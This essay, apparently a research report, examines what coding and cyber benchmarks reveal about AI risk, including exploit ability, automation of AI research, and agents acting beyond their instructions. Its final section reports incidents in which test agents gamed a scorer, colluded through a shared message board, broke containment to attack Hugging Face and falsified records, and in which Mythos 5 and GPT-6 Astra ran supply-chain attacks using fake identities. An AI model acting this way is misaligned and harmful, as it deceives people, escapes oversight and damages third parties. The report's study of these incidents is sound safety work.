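Cyber tests are more direct evidence than coding tests, so an assessor who has both should rely mainly on the cyber tests. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) cite the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for its restricted release. Coding scores are still useful as an early signal, because a large rise is a reason to run cyber tests before release. They cannot replace cyber tests, since a model that codes well can still fail at most steps of an exploit, and a small rise in coding scores may accompany a large rise in hacking ability.

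Defenders gain from the same skills. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers have since patched it. Carlini and colleagues compare such models to fuzzers, programs that find faults by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, though people once worried that they would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to help defenders more in the long run too, but accept that attackers could benefit more at first.

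That transition could be difficult because finding a vulnerability is quicker than repairing it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and an attacker needs only one that remains open. Attackers can still exploit a vulnerability after a patch is published, because the patch shows where the fault was and many users are slow to install updates. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview started from such a patch.

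Developers can also train their models to refuse hacking tasks or add safeguards that block them. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block hacking tasks, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks them and is available only to trusted partners. Such safeguards prevent some misuse, but the 2025 campaign went ahead even though Claude was trained to refuse, because the operators misled the model about the purpose of the work. It is also hard to block attackers without blocking defenders, who make many of the same requests. In a post on expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level hacking ability to everyone, and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Since October it has offered verified security professionals three levels of access.

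A more basic limit of the results on simulated networks is that AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Its 6 successes in 10 attempts therefore do not measure its chance of breaking into a bank. This limit is less reassuring for a school or small business with no security staff. AISI is now building ranges with active defences.

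### How long before the ability is freely available

Refusals and restricted access work only while the developer controls the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate comes from comparing open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On AISI's shorter tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released that February. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On the shorter tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

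The open models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests. AISI reported no notable refusals from GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals were easy to overcome. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its April 2026 abilities between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because its estimate compares models from before the jump in April. The first evidence since then suggests a longer delay for the hardest skills. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models and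 could not complete the hardest levels. It did not refuse to help with exploits and attacks.

A lag of a few months gives defenders some time to use the closed models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have similar tools without restrictions.

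## From coding skill to automated AI research

Better coding agents help AI developers as well as attackers. AI developers spend much of their time on software, so an agent that programs well can help them build its successor. In AI R&D automation, AI systems do the research and engineering that produces further AI systems. If developers automated enough of this work, AI might improve faster than people could test and supervise it.

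### The feedback loop and where it could fail

Researchers improve a language model by thinking of a change, writing the code for it, running an experiment and keeping the change if it helps. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* that many of an AI researcher's tasks would take a person only a few hours, which puts them within reach of current agents. If agents take over such tasks, the same staff can try more ideas. Some of those ideas lead to a better model, and an agent built on that model speeds up the next round.

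Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI handles the whole development cycle and each generation quickly builds a better one. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. A company with AI researchers of the same quality could run thousands or millions of copies of them.

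Good coding alone is not enough to automate AI research. Somebody has to choose which problems are worth working on, and an agent that can carry out any experiment may still choose useless ones. Experiments also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If agents produce ten times as many ideas, the company will have to delay testing most of them unless it buys more chips.

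People also have to check the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once agents wrote more of the code. A company can then let the work wait, which limits how fast the loop runs, or leave more of the checking to AI. Anthropic already has Claude review proposed changes to its code, but estimates that this would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The safety concern is that competition will push companies to remove human checks before the automatic ones are good enough. Anthropic warns that rare faults in a model's behaviour could then compound as each model builds the next.

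Finally, the gains have to build on one another. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new generation of agents has to be better than the last just to keep progress at the same pace.

### Benchmarks for AI research work

Three benchmarks test parts of this work directly. *MLE-bench* (2024), by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. According to *AutoMLGen* (2025), engineers chose the contests by hand from 586 candidates, and the agent has 24 hours. The agent receives the problem description and the data, trains a model and submits the model's results. The grader scores them with the contest's own formula and compares the score with the human leaderboard. The main measure is the share of contests in which the agent scores well enough for at least a bronze medal.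 In 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 16.9% of contests.

*FML-bench* (2025) criticises MLE-bench for emphasising data handling, organising runs and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. The harness also matters, as *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports dramatically different results for the same model in different harnesses.

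*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the work to the agent, which must reproduce the research in 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference from scratch. The agent has to work out what the researchers did, write the code and run the experiments. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide the job into 8,316 small requirements, or more than 400 per paper. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the grading software combines the marks by weight into a single score (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025). In 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% and did not beat the human baseline, set by machine-learning PhDs who attempted some of the papers. A cheaper version checks only the code, without running it, so a high score there does not show that the experiments work.

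RE-Bench has seven problems. According to *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), the agent tries in each one to make a program run faster or to lower a model's loss, a measure of its error. Testers compare the agents with human experts who work under a time limit.

| Test | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | An issue and a repository | A patch | Pass or fail |
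| MLE-bench | A contest description and data | Results from a model it has trained | Comparison with human contestants |
| PaperBench | A published paper | Code and experiments that reproduce it | Weighted share of requirements met |
| RE-Bench | A problem and a measure to improve | A faster program or a more accurate model | Size of the improvement, compared with experts |

On SWE-bench, the agent is done once its patch works. In MLE-bench and RE-Bench, its first program may run without errors and still score badly, so the agent has to work out why, try something else and judge when to stop. It also has to choose its experiments carefully, because each one uses time and computing power.

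The early scores on MLE-bench and PaperBench are out of date because later models are far stronger. Anthropic reports that scores on CORE-Bench, an easier relative of PaperBench that gives the agent the original code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results on problems like those in RE-Bench, drawing on the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their 2026 models. The models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours, but they still solved few complex debugging problems.

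All three benchmarks set the goal and supply a way to measure success. A researcher starting a new project often has neither, so even a perfect score would not show how well a model can choose which problems to work on.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have the most direct evidence on whether agents speed up their research. The figures below are all self-reported, and outsiders can check very little of them.

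Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

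This does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. As the company acknowledges, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative, because they all start from the same code. These comparisons suggest Claude has overtaken people at this kind of task, where the goal is fixed and a program can measure every attempt.

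Even a real 52-fold speed-up would make a research project less than 52 times faster if it applied to only part of the work. If writing and tuning code takes half of the project's time and nothing else changes, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/52 ≈ 0.51 of its former time, so the team would finish about twice as fast.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026. It estimated that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If Claude overrates its own role, the figure is too high, although a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

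The company has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

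Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% as evidence for acceleration, but they do not mention that Anthropic picked moments where the person's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore some evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving, but it does not show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's.

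OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the company's public prices.

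The phrase "can carry out" leaves the intern's success rate unspecified. OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

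### Whether more code means faster research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the company's typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

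Such estimates deserve caution. A 2025 METR trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive, and METR's research has also shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026, METR surveyed technical workers, who estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. The tools had improved a great deal since the trial, so the gain may well be real by now. But the survey relied on people's own estimates, so it cannot show how large the gain is.

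Software releases also don't rise in proportion to the amount of code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A later stage, plausibly review, apparently slows releases. Some of the additional code may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so the company would probably never have assigned it. Counting it as four years of saved labour would overstate how much AI research has sped up.

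### Research questions without a score

Agents have done well on at least one open research problem. Anthropic had a group of them work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the result under the weak supervisor alone and the result when the strong model trains on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, about ten times the hours two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

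Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper worthy of a top conference on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips and full access to the web, but it could not look up the answers because they were not online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

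The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automatic reviewers pointed out a weakness in the design, the agents added caveats to the text instead of changing the experiment. They left more than half of the model budget unspent, and their papers broke the conference's length rules.

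The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. That probably did not decide the outcome, because the automatic reviews the agents obtained while working never recommended acceptance either. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there are newer models than the two in the study. No one gave human researchers the same question and six-day limit, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better in that time. It does show that these agents failed at deciding which experiments to run, which they mostly don't have to do in the benchmarks.

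How much this slows the feedback loop depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an agent with poor judgement could still do most of the work while people choose the direction. The two rejections do not refute this view, because a conference paper has to be original and many useful improvements to a model are not. But the agents also persisted with unpromising approaches, which would waste computing power in incremental work too.

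### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, express the last weak point, whether gains compound, as a condition that data can test. Their measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency. If a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability, efficiency has doubled. Simplified, the condition is

*s* = *r* × *e* × *k* > 1

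where *s* is the strength of the loop. The other three terms are as follows:

- *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- *e* is the proportional rise in research effort when the company's model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *k* converts efficiency into index points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

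If *s* is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, even if the company adds no people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. If *s* is below 1, progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

For *r*, they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The loop then sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each new index point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

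To see how close companies are, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show any benefit from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index. If Anthropic's researchers now produce 4 times as much, as they estimated in the poll, each point has multiplied their output by 4^(1/16) = 1.09, a gain of 9%. That gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

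The answer is sensitive to both of the uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think that 4 times is very likely too high, and METR's survey suggests 1.4 to 2, although its respondents were not Anthropic's researchers. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting these values into their formula, and changing nothing else, gives the following loop strengths:

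| Gain in researchers' output over 16 index points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop exceeds 1 only when the two highest values are combined. Even these figures may be too high. Research effort includes chips as well as people, so a researcher who produces 4 times as much does not quadruple it. Effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. On the other hand, the estimates are averages since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each index point is now worth more than before. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but do not rule it out for the near future.

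A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a good deal. Each gain leads to a smaller one. If staff and chips keep growing at the same rate, a loop of strength *s* makes total progress at least 1/(1 − *s*) times what it would be without the loop. At a strength of 0.5, the pace would eventually double and then level off, so supervisors would have half as long to test each advance, even without runaway growth.

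An acceleration could also be brief. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other process still needs as much power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check.

For the same reason, AI could advance quickly in some fields and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in tasks such as software and mathematics than across the whole economy. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives a related reason, which is that a developer can have an AI write many mathematics problems and keep only those with answers that check out, providing endless training material. Most other work can't be checked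 this way. But a program can check whether an exploit works, so the bottleneck gives assessors of cyber misuse little reassurance.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The lowest figure in the table above, 0.14, implies a similar shortfall, but if the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report is right, the loop would fall short by a factor of less than 2. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on how far one trusts researchers' estimates of their own productivity. Naam still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

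Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each step requires more research spending than the last, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from useless to outstanding within a few years. In his view, both fields have many undiscovered results that take persistence more than genius to find. The comparison holds for work like Anthropic's speed-up test, where a computer can check immediately whether an idea has worked. It is weaker for the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, where the agents could not detect that they were pursuing a poor approach.

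Several leaders of the field think that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has already begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that it "is starting to happen across the industry". In the same month, more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to the Israeli news site Srugim in *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers"), they expect that within the next few years AI could fully automate research projects that now take people months, and that one organisation could then command the equivalent of millions of first-rate researchers. They also expect that as people take less part in the research, they will find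 it harder to understand how the systems make decisions and what those systems can do.

Amodei and the paper are less at odds with Cunningham and colleagues than they may seem, because a process can start long before it sustains itself, and the paper asks governments to prepare for an explosion that may or may not come. Its main warning is that once an explosion has begun, the opportunity to act may be gone. If this is right, a government cannot wait for proof that the loop has passed 1. Clark and Pachocki work for companies that gain when people believe their products are powerful, but they are also asking for limits on those companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

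The strongest evidence on their side came later in the autumn, when METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. In the passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guesses, from data the public cannot see, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI has added about 70% to the earlier pace. A loop well below the self-sustaining level could produce such a gain, so the finding is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. It is stronger evidence against the view that agents merely produce more code.

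Forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. Clark puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8%. An AI system could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress, for instance if it still had to wait for chips.

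Even a strong feedback loop takes time, because a developer has to train and test each new model before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats this generation time as a neglected factor. It also shows that growth that becomes infinite in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in this way. Safety testing takes up part of each cycle, so a company that wants to go faster has a reason to shorten the testing.

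Better data from the companies could narrow the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents, and how fast their algorithms are improving. An experiment that randomly varied research teams' staff and computing power would give the best evidence, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with both. If twice the researchers would add little without more chips, then millions of digital researchers would add much less than one would expect from their number.

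## Coding agents that act outside their instructions

The third argument from coding scores to danger concerns agents that do things nobody ordered, which neither attackers nor AI developers want. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra are meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

An agent does serious harm without orders only if three conditions hold together:

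- Capability: the agent is able to do the harmful thing.
- Propensity: it tends to do such things although nobody has told it to.
- Opportunity: it can reach something worth damaging, and nothing stops it in time.

A coding benchmark measures only capability. Its score does not depend on whether the agent followed its instructions, and it does not measure the agent's opportunity to act outside them. That opportunity depends on the people who run the agent, who can remove much of it by giving the agent a machine with no internet connection and no stored passwords.

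### Why the same misjudgement becomes more dangerous

Suppose an agent has to repair a sales-reporting program and has no permission to open the company's customer database. A weak agent that decides to open it anyway may guess a password, get an error and give up, while a strong agent that makes the same decision may find a working password in an old settings file and overwrite the records.

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent 10,000 jobs and the agent tries to overstep its instructions in 1% of them, or 100 times. An agent that succeeds in 2% of those attempts causes two incidents, while one that succeeds in 60% causes 60, even though both are equally likely to try.

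Results from AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, suggest that success rates can rise sharply from one model to the next. The range simulates the well-defended network of a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over the network every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had told the models to attack, so the result does not show whether they would attack without being told to. But if all three did so against a similar network, only the two Astra models would be likely to get in.

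The range was easier than AISI intended. A fault in its router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. No security staff were watching, and AISI had switched off a Windows protection for technical reasons.

Greater skill can also give an agent more opportunity to act outside its instructions. Companies have reason to give a better agent more access, and an agent that can break out of a sealed environment is no longer limited to the access it was given. AISI has built a separate test of the ability to escape, SandboxEscapeBench.

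AISI also tests skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, where its operators might be unable to switch it off. According to its Frontier AI Trends Report, success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Success on hour-long software tasks also rose steeply over a similar period, so coding scores were at least a rough guide to the trend. AISI considered models unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, which are harder than its controlled tests. These results, too, measure only capability, since a model that can copy itself on request may never try to do so on its own.

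### The attack on Hugging Face

All three conditions held in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

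The agents were taking a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit. The instructions allowed the agent to use only that vulnerability. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited that way, which they had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

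Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board in a shared store of software packages, and roughly 1,200 agents came to use it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

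On 11 July the agents began to attack Hugging Face, an outside company, and about 700 of them eventually took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents were still pursuing a test score, and they attacked the company to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. They reasoned that joining would help the whole group, and they seemed generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher suggested that this inclination came from training, because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents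 as instructions.

Together the agents reached several goals that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time can therefore understate what a large group could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models were operating under reduced safeguards when they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) as of security. The behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that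 its models were breaking out of their test environments.

The incident provides limited evidence about the agents that customers use. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters against hacking. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe.

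The investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. They warn that these copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, so the report may be too charitable to those agents. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that an agent had falsified, though the investigators found only small and obvious cases.

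### AISI's test runs of July 2026

Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in all. The breakdown by model combines AISI's figures with those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026):

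| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, a form of supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people will later install). It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

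Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 21% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3%. The difference is probably not just chance, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's single line of activity, so they represent fewer than 19 separate decisions to overstep.

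AISI accepts part of the blame. It had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. Agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain their behavior.

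The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name suits an agent that fulfills a request by means the person would never have approved. AISI also observes that in several cases the agent failed only because an alert person stopped it, and that such vigilance would not reliably stop a more capable agent.

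To investigate why Mythos 5 had attacked, AISI and Anthropic then recreated the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often argued that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

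In some versions, AISI changed the model's summary of earlier events to state that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall. This makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. But the targets in these recreations were simulated, so the model may have correctly concluded that they were, but for bad reasons, and the same conclusion was wrong in July.

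Anthropic replayed the original attempt from a chosen point in its transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Every replay began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the model's usual rate of attack. The comparison between models is more useful because all four started from the same point, although only Mythos 5 was continuing its own work.

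### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, this time entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Like Mythos 5 in July, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. It also posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

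AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

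The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and, because of them, done things it would not do in the real world. AISI concludes only that the model could attempt the same behaviour there.

### What the missing safeguards change

OpenAI's agents, AISI's July runs and the Astra simulation all lacked the usual filters against hacking, so their rates cannot be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would carry out such an attack. Each agent was also told to break into something, which made attacking the wrong target a smaller step than it would be for an agent repairing a website.

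The missing filters weaken the evidence on propensity less, because a classifier blocks an action that the model has already chosen, and switching it off reveals that choice. The filters also protect only the systems that have them. AISI warns that harm could come from capable agents inside AI laboratories or at trusted partners, where developers sometimes switch safeguards off deliberately.

SABER, a benchmark for coding agents, tests for harmful actions in more ordinary work. It has a model carry out a series of actions in a realistic software project, then examines the resulting state of the project. Most earlier safety tests checked whether a model refused a dangerous request. They could miss an agent that does damage while carrying out a reasonable request, for instance by deleting files it should have left alone. A benchmark that runs only the hidden tests could also miss such damage.

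Even the best model on SABER had a harmful-violation rate of more than 54%. The benchmark is designed to find unsafe actions, so this figure does not show how often agents damage projects in ordinary use. SABER also classifies violations by cause, and the pattern differs between models, so a remedy for one model may do little for another. A violation can result from carelessness or from deliberate disobedience, and developers need to know which, because more skill might cure carelessness.

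### Bad containment or a growing tendency

Some of these events look like failures by the people running the tests. Willison describes the July runs as AISI accidentally attacking other companies while its models' safety filters were off. Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation even better, because the company reports that in four cases Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If testers cause the problem, they can largely solve it with isolated machines, solvable tasks and clear limits. Even if testers are at fault, incidents would have become more frequent as models grew more skilled, because the same mistakes now have larger consequences.

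Others think the models themselves tend to act outside their instructions. One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". Clearer instructions did not fully stop Astra, and telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did not stop it. Both results are evidence against the view that bad setups explain all of this behavior.

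It is much less certain whether the tendency grows with skill. The rate of completed attacks rose from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2% across three OpenAI models, but this rate depends on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. If Sol and Astra had both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, their rates of 6.3% and 29.2% would mean that Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. AISI also found that Astra engaged more often in the wider range of attack activities, so skill probably does not explain the whole difference. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 produced biased justifications more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

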